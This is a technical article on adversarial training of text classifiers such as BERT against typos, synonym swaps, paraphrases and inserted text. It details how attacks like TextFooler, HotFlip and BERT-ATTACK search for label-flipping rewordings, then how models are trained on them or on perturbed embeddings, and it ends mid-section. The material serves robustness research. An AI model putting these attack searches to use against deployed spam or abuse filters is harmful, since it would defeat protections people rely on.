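# Adversarial training against linguistic perturbations, from encoder classifiers to decoder-based language models

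## Text classifiers, altered wording and the idea of adversarial training

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and they do well on texts that resemble their training data. But many change their answer when someone misspells a word, replaces it with a synonym or rephrases the sentence, even though a human reader would put the altered text in the same category. Spammers were already misspelling words to get past filters in the early 2000s. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness. During training, a procedure looks for alterations that make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns to answer correctly on them. The method comes from image recognition. Applying it to text requires deciding which alterations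 leave the right answer unchanged, a problem that mostly does not arise with images.

### From a review to a label

*Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) uses this line of film criticism as an example: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". The correct label is "positive". A neural network computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. The vocabulary of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has no entry for "communicates", so its tokeniser splits the word into "communicate" and "s". The other eleven words stay whole, which makes thirteen tokens.

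The model represents each input token as a vector called an embedding (768 numbers in the base-size BERT). These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, so the vector for "beautiful" comes to reflect the "rather" before it. A small output layer then converts one of the final vectors into a probability for each label, such as 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative, and the classifier returns the more probable label.

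Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine all these computations, to lower a loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 1.20 when it is 0.30. Developers usually start with a model already pretrained on a huge body of unlabelled text and continue training it on labelled reviews, a step called fine-tuning.

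An encoder is a language model in which every token can attend to all the tokens before and after it. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*, and RoBERTa is a later model with the same design. Pretraining hides some of the tokens and trains the model to fill them in. Adding a single output layer and fine-tuning then turns the model into a classifier. Encoders do not generate text easily and have lost most of the field's attention, but they are still heavily used. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) counted 90 million downloads of the base-size BERT in March 2025 alone.

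A decoder processes text from left to right and predicts the next token, so each token can draw only on what precedes it. Llama and Qwen, from Meta and Alibaba, are decoders. A decoder can generate text by repeatedly appending its prediction and predicting again, so developers can use it to classify in two ways. They can attach an output layer to the last token's vector, as they would with an encoder, or they can prompt the model for the label and use the word it generates. The readout is the place in the network from which the classification comes. An encoder and a decoder can differ only in their attention pattern and pretraining objective, as in the pairs that Weller and colleagues trained at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters.

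### Four ways to alter the review

A linguistic perturbation is a change to the wording or spelling of a text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Most of the research covers four perturbation types.

| Perturbation type | The review after the change |
|---|---|
| Character edit | that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human natuee |
| Word substitution | that loves its characters and communicates something rather lovely about human nature |
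| Paraphrase | fond of the people in it, and with a rather beautiful point to make about mankind |
| Inserted text | that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature and true is true |

The typo is the smallest of these changes to a reader, but it substantially alters the network's input. Kumar and colleagues show that BERT's tokeniser has no entry for "natuee" and splits it into "nat", "ue" and "e", whose embeddings are unrelated to nature. Other character edits insert a letter, delete one or swap two adjacent letters.

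A word substitution usually replaces one token with another and leaves the rest unchanged. The replacement may come from a thesaurus, from a list of words with similar vectors, or from a language model that fills the gap with a plausible word. A paraphrase can change every token and their order. Inserted text leaves the original tokens in place and adds others that have no bearing on the label. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of altered texts, includes insertions such as the phrase "and true is true" and random web addresses.

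*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide from the TextAttack software library for running such attacks, separates alterations that look like the original from alterations that mean the same. Typos belong to the first group, while synonyms and paraphrases belong to the second and have to preserve meaning, which causes most of the difficulty.

### The correct label must stay the same

An altered review is a fair test only if its original label is still correct. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call this property validity. A valid alteration can still change the meaning slightly, as when "characters" becomes "heroes" in the review but the sentiment stays positive. Conversely, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English,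 for which changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

A program can alter an image without changing what it shows by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to see. In a well-known demonstration, such a shift changes a classifier's answer from "pig" to "airliner". The two pictures look identical, so nobody has to check whether the second still shows a pig. In text, every edit is visible, and there is no word a thousandth of the way from "beautiful" to "ugly". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) accordingly treats the choice of permitted alterations as a great challenge for text. Even changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "not funny" becomes "now funny".

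The clearest failures come from automatically chosen "synonyms" that change a sentence's meaning. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, gives the example "the acting is amateurish", which a classifier correctly labels negative. Two attacks misspell the last word, as "amateirish" and "aateurish", and the classifier wrongly switches to positive both times. A third attack replaces the word with "enthusiastic" and is also counted as a success because the classifier switches to positive, even though positive is now the correct label.

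How common such cases are depends heavily on what researchers asked their human judges. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the word-substitution attack TextFooler, had judges compare original and altered film reviews and reported an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues objected that people will call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's output averaged 3.28, below the 4 that meant "agree". In one favourable review, the attack had replaced "riveting" with "baffling". When Morris and colleagues tightened the attack's automatic checks to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

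Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reported the harshest results in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Their judges accepted only 24% of TextFooler's individual swaps when shown in context. If each swap passes with probability 0.24 and the swaps are independent, a text with three of them passes with probability 0.24³, about 1.4%. Applying this reasoning to four attacks, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. But the estimate requires every swap to be acceptable, which is much stricter than the label condition, since a positive review can contain a few clumsy synonyms and still be positive.

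Studies that asked people for the label itself give milder results. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks, and the participants assigned the wrong label to 28% of them. They also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Participants still labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly, close to the rate for the originals, but only 55% for two attacks that used a language model to propose replacements, which is barely better than guessing. Results also vary by task. Asthana and colleagues found that about half of the attacked sentiment texts kept their label, compared with 81% of abusive comments. Newer attacks still change the sentiment that readers perceive. In *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), volunteers recovered the original sentiment of 63% to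 70% of short attacked reviews, depending on the attack.

This is partly to be expected, because an attack keeps only the altered texts that change the classifier's prediction. If the classifier is accurate, reversing a text's actual sentiment is one of the easiest ways to do that.

Human filtering works but discards many examples. Wang and colleagues found that four out of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of their generated examples. Researchers now often use language models as filters instead. For most of its altered texts, *DecisionRobust* (2026) requires that two outside models both recover the reference answer without seeing it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two model judges on a related task, deciding whether an edited restaurant review expresses the same opinion of the food and the service. The better judge agreed with the human majority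 in 92% of cases, about as often as a single human annotator did, and the weaker one in 77% to 84%. Model judges are therefore usable if researchers have checked the particular judge against human annotators.

### Random noise and the worst case

A type of alteration can be harmless on average and still include versions that cause the classifier to make errors. Suppose a review can be altered in 1,000 permitted ways and the classifier gets ten of the altered reviews wrong. A random alteration then causes an error 1% of the time, but someone who can try all 1,000 will always find one that does.

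Kumar and colleagues tested random typos by replacing randomly chosen characters with those on neighbouring keys, in both the training and test data. With 5% of characters replaced, BERT's F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that behaves much like accuracy here) on short review sentences fell from 0.89 to 0.80. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) instead chose which words to misspell by ranking them by gradient, meaning how strongly the loss responds to a small change in a word's embedding. Their BERT classifier scored 92.9% on clean sentences, 91.7% with one typo in the least influential word, 86.1% with one in a randomly chosen word, and 69.0% with one in the most influential word.

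Even the 86.1% probably reflects some selection of typos. Sun and colleagues describe a procedure that tries several typos at the chosen word and stops when one changes the answer. This would explain why ten typos in random words lowered accuracy to 39.3%, well below chance. Strictly, an adversarial example is a perturbed input chosen because it makes the model fail. Adversarial training aims to protect against the worst typo, while training on random typos protects against the average one.

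### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this aim into one expression. Adapted to text, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an original review and $y$ its correct label. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains all the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker or the training procedure is allowed to use, such as every version with at most two typos. $L(\theta, x', y)$ is the loss on one altered version $x'$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. The inner maximisation finds the version with the highest loss, which amounts to attacking the model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages these highest losses over reviews and labels drawn from the data distribution $D$, in practice over the training set. The outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to reduce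 that average.

Suppose the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original review, 0.80 on a version with a synonym and 0.30 on a version with a typo. The losses are 0.05, 0.22 and 1.20. Ordinary training would update the parameters using the original, whereas adversarial training uses the version with the typo, which has the highest loss. After the update, a different version may have the highest loss, so the search must be repeated. If $S(x)$ contains only $x$, the expression reduces to ordinary training.

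The label $y$ is the same for every $x'$, so the perturbation set must contain only rewordings that keep the original label. If the set for "the acting is amateurish" includes the "enthusiastic" version, the model is trained to classify praise as negative. This does measurable harm. Morris and colleagues found that adversarial training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy, while training on examples from their stricter version of the attack did not.

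The objective is attractive because a low enough loss on every member of $S(x)$ guarantees that no permitted alteration can change the answer. This guarantee holds only within $S(x)$, and only if the search has found the true maximum, which is hard for text. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million, so practical search procedures find a version with high loss, but not necessarily the highest.

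The search for the worst case is more manageable in image recognition. Minimising a worst-case loss is an old idea in statistics, which Mądry and colleagues trace to Abraham Wald. Earlier work on images had approximated the worst case with a single step that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues instead took many small steps, keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The search ended at similar losses from 100,000 random starting points per image, which suggested that it came close to the worst loss such methods can find. Their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

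None of this transfers directly to text, because words cannot be changed in small numerical steps. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) explains that the inner maximisation takes a lot of computation for text, and that researchers have responded either by generating altered texts and adding them to the training data, or by shifting the embeddings of unchanged words.

### Measuring robustness

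Three metrics describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 test reviews correctly, and 30 after an attack. Its clean accuracy is 90/100, or 90%, and its accuracy under attack is 30/100, or 30%. The attack overturned 60 of the 90 correct answers, so the attack success rate is 60/90, or 66.7%. The ten reviews that the classifier got wrong from the start count against it in accuracy under attack. They play no part in the attack success rate, because there was nothing to overturn. It follows that

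accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

here 0.90 × 0.333 = 0.30.

The attack success rate can mislead on its own. If a second classifier labels only 60 reviews correctly before the attack and 30 after it, its attack success rate is 50%. This lower rate makes it look more robust than the first, but both classifiers label 30 reviews correctly after the attack, and the second is much less accurate on unaltered text.

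Both measures also depend on the attack. A weak search misses alterations that would have worked, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Invalid alterations make it look less robust. If 15 of the 60 successful attacks above actually reversed the review's sentiment, the classifier classified those 15 correctly. Unless the attacker can find valid alterations to replace them, the classifier's accuracy under attack is 45% and the attack success rate is 50%.

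## Training on text altered to fool the model

The most direct form of adversarial training on text uses reworded sentences that a person can read and check. Finding them is difficult because each of thousands of reviews needs a rewording that fools the model, and the search should preferably be repeated as the model changes.

Researchers developed the main methods between 2017 and 2021 on networks much smaller than today's language models, so the results below are historical. In a 2017 forerunner, Yitong Li, Trevor Cohn and Timothy Baldwin trained sentiment classifiers on sentences they had corrupted in linguistically plausible ways, by replacing words with related ones or changing the syntax. Later methods add an attack that searches for alterations the model gets wrong, which the 2017 work did not do.

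### The parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits attacks into four components. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, which usually means that the classifier, if that is the target, has returned any wrong label. A transformation generates altered versions of the text, for instance by swapping a word for a neighbour in a thesaurus. Constraints filter out versions that seem to change the meaning or break the grammar. A search method selects which versions to try, and in what order. In the min-max objective, the transformation and constraints define the perturbation set $S(x)$, while the goal function and search method carry out the inner maximisation.

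The split matters because an attack can succeed more often through either a better search or looser constraints. TextFooler's apparent advantage over an older attack based on a genetic algorithm came from its looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints in their separate study of attack quality, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1%), though it needed about 40 times as many queries to the model.

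### A greedy attack, step by step

TextFooler needs only the probabilities that the classifier returns. It first ranks the words of the text by deleting them one at a time and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a deletion changes the predicted label, the word's score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label. TextFooler leaves function words such as "the" and "when" out of the ranking, since replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

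The attack then takes the most influential word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of "counter-fitted" word vectors, which were adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A candidate must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word (1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction) and be the same part of speech. The altered sentence must also stay close to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector.

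The classifier scores every candidate that survives. If any of them changes the classifier's prediction, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. Sometimes one swap is enough. In an example from the TextAttack paper, a BERT classifier labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

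Much of the attack's effect comes from using the ranking to choose which words to change. On film reviews of about 20 words, *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. Changing the same share of words, chosen at random, lowered accuracy only to 68.3%.

Other attacks follow the same procedure but change the transformation. *TextBugger* (2018) generates five "bugs" for each influential word, most of them typos such as a deleted inner letter, and uses the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) generates substitutes by giving BERT the whole sentence with no word hidden, because a model filling the gap in "I like the ___" could predict "dog" as easily as "cat". BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to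 filter out antonyms.

### Replacing characters along the gradient

An attacker who can see the model's parameters can avoid most of these queries. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads characters. At each position $i$, the input is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current character. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ moves the 1 from one place in the list to another, and the derivatives of the loss $L$ give an estimate of the effect:

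$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give these derivatives for every position and every character. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and an attack that relied on queries would have to try each of them to make the same comparison.

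The estimate is exact only for tiny changes, and swapping a character is a larger change. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses a beam search to keep the ten most promising partial solutions. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of news items, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9. Changing only "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier relabel a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

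The method works less well on words. Ebrahimi and colleagues had to add constraints on similarity and part of speech, and then found one-word or two-word changes that caused misclassification in only 41 sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. BERT's tokeniser adds another obstacle. Ivgi and Berant (2021) point out in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* that a word that takes up one token cannot simply be replaced by one that takes up three.

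### What the search costs

Suppose a review has 20 words, each word has 50 permitted substitutes, and the attack replaces exactly four words. There are 4,845 ways to choose the four positions and 50⁴ = 6,250,000 ways to fill them, so the number of candidates is

$$\binom{20}{4} \times 50^4 = 4{,}845 \times 6{,}250{,}000 \approx 3 \times 10^{10}.$$

At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take almost a year. If the attack can replace any number of words, the count rises to 51²⁰ − 1, or about 10³⁴.

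A greedy search like TextFooler's needs 20 queries to rank the words and 50 for each of the four replacements, or 220 in total. TextFooler's measured average on 20-word reviews was 166, because its filters remove some substitutes and many attacks succeed before the fourth replacement. Without the ranking, a greedy search would try every substitute for every remaining word at each step, which would take 50 × (20 + 19 + 18 + 17) = 3,700 queries.

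A search that makes fewer queries is less thorough. In an illustration by Ivgi and Berant, the best first substitution lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and the second best to 0.65, but only the second leads to a version that fools the model. A greedy search, which takes the best substitution at each step, never finds that version. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) measured the loss by running different searches over the same substitutes, against BERT on restaurant and business reviews. Ranking words by deletion took 238 queries on average and succeeded 54.3% of the time. Plain greedy search took 1,480 queries for 63.2%, and a beam search that kept eight candidates took 9,674 for 67.3%. Ranking by the gradient succeeded almost as often as ranking by deletion, at 53.7%, with only 94 queries. The 13-point gap between the deletion ranking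 and the beam search is a serious flaw when measuring robustness, but making a fortieth as many queries can easily justify it when attacking a whole training set.

### The training loop

Training on the results follows a simple cycle.

1. Fine-tune the model on the original texts.
2. Attack it on some or all of the training texts, and give the altered versions their original labels.
3. Mix these with unaltered texts and update the model's parameters.
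4. Attack the updated model to get fresh examples, and return to step 3.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\big]$$

where $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the altered text that the attack finds and $\alpha$ sets its weight, 1 in their experiments. The first term, which the pure min-max objective lacks, keeps the model accurate on ordinary text. The $\theta$ inside $A$ is the reason for step 4, since the most damaging text changes with the parameters.

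In many early experiments, researchers left out step 4. They attacked a finished model, added the successful examples to the training data, and trained a new model once. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that this modestly raised accuracy under attack on short reviews, from 11.5% to 18.7%. But when Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random initialisations, they found no significant change in robustness and a lot of variation between runs. They suggest that the original result came from a single lucky run.

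HotFlip was fast enough to create new examples at every training step. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped a fifth of the characters at once after a single backward pass. Training on these examples lowered the success rate of their full attack from 98.2% to 69.3%, and the error rate on clean text from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training against an attack that tried random character changes, without gradients, lowered the success rate only to 95.6%. The model trained with HotFlip was still poorly protected, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to training on the quick attack but testing against beam search, which is strictly stronger.

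### A2T: a cheaper attack, repeated every epoch

Word-substitution attacks on BERT were too slow to generate new adversarial examples at every training step. Memory was also a limit, because the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses as a filter can take up 9 gigabytes on the graphics card that trains the model. Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to address both problems. It ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the text's length. Its sentence filter is a smaller model that needs a tenth of the memory. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. At those rates, one pass over the 20,000 reviews in Yoo and Qi's training set would take about 33 hours instead of 96.

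A2T also saves time by attacking only part of the training data. The model trains for one epoch (one pass through the data) on clean text and then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, A2T shuffles the data and generates new adversarial examples until they amount to 20% of the training set. If an attack fails, A2T skips that text and tries another. Raising the share above 20% did not make the model more robust.

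On the long film reviews, this training cut A2T's own success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, and on short reviews from 20.9% to 13.2%. A model is expected to resist the attack it trained on, so Yoo and Qi also tested four published word-substitution attacks, with widely varying results. On long reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0%, and that of a particle-swarm attack from 43.8% to 16.5%. On short reviews, TextFooler's rate barely changed, from 91.6% to 90.6%, and on Yelp reviews it was slightly higher against the trained model than against the original. A2T's constraints are much stricter than TextFooler's, so TextFooler can still use many substitutions that did not appear in training.

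Yoo and Qi got part of the benefit without using an attack. When they instead added about as many texts that they had translated into German and back, A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1% on long reviews but changed by less than two points on short ones.

### Fixed, fresh and random examples compared

Ivgi and Berant made the cleanest comparison of these options, because they held the perturbation set constant. The set contains every version of a text with at most a tenth of its words replaced by synonyms, after filtering for part of speech, fluency and meaning. Their attack used best-first search, which works like greedy search but keeps a list of all the versions it has scored, so it can return to an earlier one when a promising path fails. In training, the attack could make up to 1,000 queries per text. Half of each batch was clean text, and half was text attacked at that point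 in training.

The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, on short film reviews, long film reviews and yes/no questions about a paragraph. BERT classifies the reviews, and the larger RoBERTa answers the questions. The last column shows how many times longer training took on the long reviews.

| Added training examples | Short reviews | Long reviews | Questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
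| None | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| 12 random versions of each text | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5× |
| One attacked version, generated once | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60× |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, regenerated | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249× |
| Best-first attack, regenerated | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 271× |

On the long reviews, accuracy under attack is 54.3% when the best-first attack runs once before training and 78.9% when it runs throughout to generate fresh examples, with no loss of accuracy on clean text. Search quality also matters, because picking the worst of 1,000 random versions takes nearly as much computation but gives accuracy ten points lower.

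Plain random substitution does surprisingly well. Generating twelve random versions of each text takes no queries to the model, and training on them beats the one-off attack on long reviews with a fifth of the compute. On the questions, the difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs. The comparison is a little unfair to the attack, which supplies one example per text instead of twelve. Training on one random version per text reached only 50.3% on long reviews, so an example chosen by the attack helps more than a random one. But random examples take so little compute that a developer can use many of them, and Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of attacking once and retraining is misguided.

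The methods differ little on the short reviews. After filtering, a short review has about 28 permitted versions on average, while a long one has around 10⁶⁴. A dozen random samples cover much of a set of 28, so a clever search has little left to find.

The gains also held under a different search method. Under a genetic attack not used in training, the undefended model had 54.1% accuracy on long reviews and the best-first model had 81.9%. The attack drew on the same synonyms, though, so this result doesn't show whether the gains extend to typos or paraphrases. The drawback of best-first training is that it takes 271 times as long. An existing method that perturbs embeddings instead of words reached 62.5% on the long reviews while less than doubling training time.

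### How a wrong label does damage

An altered text keeps its original label even when a substitution reverses its meaning. Ivgi and Berant found a case in which TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review.

Such an example has a large influence on the model. With the usual loss, an example raises the score of its assigned label in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. A model that classifies the altered review correctly might give "positive" a probability of 0.05, which makes this factor 0.95. For an ordinary review whose label already has a probability of 0.95, the factor is 0.05. One mislabelled text therefore has as much influence as 19 ordinary ones, and it trains the model to ignore the word that determines the review's sentiment.

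Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, trace many of the bad substitutes to the lists from which attacks choose. They counted how many of the top 30 candidates for each attacked word were synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. The average was about 1.2 when the candidates came from counter-fitted vectors and about 0.4 when BERT filled a gap. Even an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet matched the sense of the original word in only 20% of 26,600 swaps. It ignores context, so it may replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". Matching the word's sense is a stricter test than training requires, since the review stays positive. Chiang and Lee also found that the usual similarity filters let many bad substitutes through. One likely reason is that TextFooler's sentence filter compares windows of 15 words, of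 which 14 may be identical.

Yoo and Qi tried a variant of A2T that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions instead of counter-fitted vectors. Training with this variant lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 90.3% to 87.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the standard A2T left it at 90.2%. RoBERTa also looked more vulnerable than BERT to this variant, but Yoo and Qi suspect that it was better at detecting changes in meaning.

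The TextAttack paper reports a more drastic case, using a small recurrent network and 3,000 training sentences. Training on TextFooler's output raised accuracy under that attack from 2.2% to 29.6%, but clean accuracy dropped from 77.3% to 61.9%. The altered texts replaced the originals in this experiment, which probably explains some of the loss. It can't explain all of it, because the same procedure with typos, which rarely reverse a sentence's meaning, lowered clean accuracy by only one point after the same number of epochs.

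Stricter constraints protect the labels but leave far fewer examples to train on. When Morris and colleagues attacked 9,595 short reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and their stricter version of it produced 825.

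## Training on altered embeddings

Searching word by word for adversarial rewordings of a training set takes a lot of computation, and some of the rewordings no longer match their original labels. Embedding-space training avoids this search by leaving the text unchanged and adding small vectors to the embeddings, in a direction computed with one backward pass through the network. However, the altered embeddings rarely correspond to any text, so a model can learn to resist them and still fail on text with a typo.

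### Why vectors can move and words cannot

A gradient measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in the input, but a token can only be replaced whole. HotFlip computes gradients for text, but only to estimate which replacement would increase the loss most.

The network first looks up each token's embedding, and every later operation is arithmetic on continuous numbers. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore perturbed the embeddings instead of the text. Let $e$ be the embeddings of a whole text, joined end to end. For the thirteen-token film review in base-size BERT, $e$ is a list of 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers. The backward pass that computes gradients for the parameters can also compute $g = \partial L/\partial e$, which has one entry for each of these numbers.

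A model could make any shift of a fixed size harmless by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 across the words of the training set.

### The best single step

For a small shift $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(e+\delta) \approx L(e) + g\cdot\delta.$$

The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so the most damaging shift is the one that maximises the dot product $g\cdot\delta$. A longer shift can always give a larger product, so the method has to limit the length, and the most damaging shift depends on how the method measures length.

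The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the shifts with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ form a ball. The dot product equals $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when $\delta$ has the full permitted length and points in the same direction as $g$:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g\cdot\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2.$$

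The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so each coordinate can move independently by up to $\varepsilon$. The dot product is a sum of terms $g_i\delta_i$, and each term is largest when $\delta_i$ takes the full $\varepsilon$ with the sign of $g_i$:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta^* = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

This second rule is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy devised it for images, where it changes every pixel by the same small amount.

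Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the gradient is $g = (3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The gradient has length 5, so the $\ell_2$ step is 0.5 × (3, −4)/5 = (0.3, −0.4), and the predicted increase in the loss is 3 × 0.3 + (−4) × (−0.4) = 2.5. The FGSM step is (0.5, −0.5), with a predicted increase of 3.5. This increase is larger because the $\ell_\infty$ limit with the same $\varepsilon$ permits a longer shift, of length 0.71.

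### Why random noise is weaker

Adding random noise to the embeddings would be simpler still, since it needs no gradient. But in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With $D$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.01 for the 9,984 coordinates of the film review. A random shift therefore changes the loss by roughly a hundredth as much as the best shift of the same length, and half the time it lowers the loss. The difference is much smaller in two dimensions, so two-dimensional pictures are misleading here. With $g = (3, -4)$, a random shift of length 0.5 would raise or lower the loss by 1.6 on average, compared with 2.5 for the best shift.

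Miyato and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial shifts on long film reviews, using a recurrent network (a design that reads text word by word and predates BERT). The network's error rate on unaltered reviews was 7.39% with ordinary training, 7.20% with random noise and 6.21% with adversarial shifts.

### Several steps, and what FreeLB saves

The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the shift grows, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry and colleagues used on images, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write a step of length $\alpha$ as

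$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ replaces any shift that lies outside the ball with the nearest point in it. For a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it shrinks (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, to (0.3, −0.4).

The stated radius can be much larger than the shifts applied in training. Wang and Lin used a software library's default settings for PGD and FreeLB: five steps of size 0.03, a starting shift of size 0.05 and a limit of 1. If each step has a fixed length, as in the formula, the shift can grow to at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20, so the projection has no effect.

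Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, so PGD with many steps can make training ten times slower. Zhu and colleagues noticed that it also wastes most of this work. Every backward pass can yield the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost, but PGD uses the parameter gradient only at the final shift. Their method, FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", averages the parameter gradients from all $K$ steps and then updates the parameters once, with learning rate $\tau$:

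$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(e+\delta_t,\,y).$$

The model thus learns from $K$ versions of each text, from a small random shift to a strongly adversarial one, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. An earlier "free" method for images updated the parameters at every step, so each shift targeted a model that had already changed. Dropout causes a similar problem in fine-tuning because it randomly switches off parts of the network. If different parts are off at each step, each step attacks a different network. Keeping the same parts off across steps raised RoBERTa's median accuracy on a small inference task from 87.1% to 88.1%.

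Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than build a defence. FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They also measured robustness inside the ball, using 2,000 steps of PGD to search for the worst shift. On a paraphrase-detection task, the median increase in RoBERTa's loss was 0.0102 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0057 after PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. Searches from 100 random starting points ended at almost the same loss, so the inner maximisation seems to work much more reliably here than greedy search does on words.

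### Virtual adversarial training

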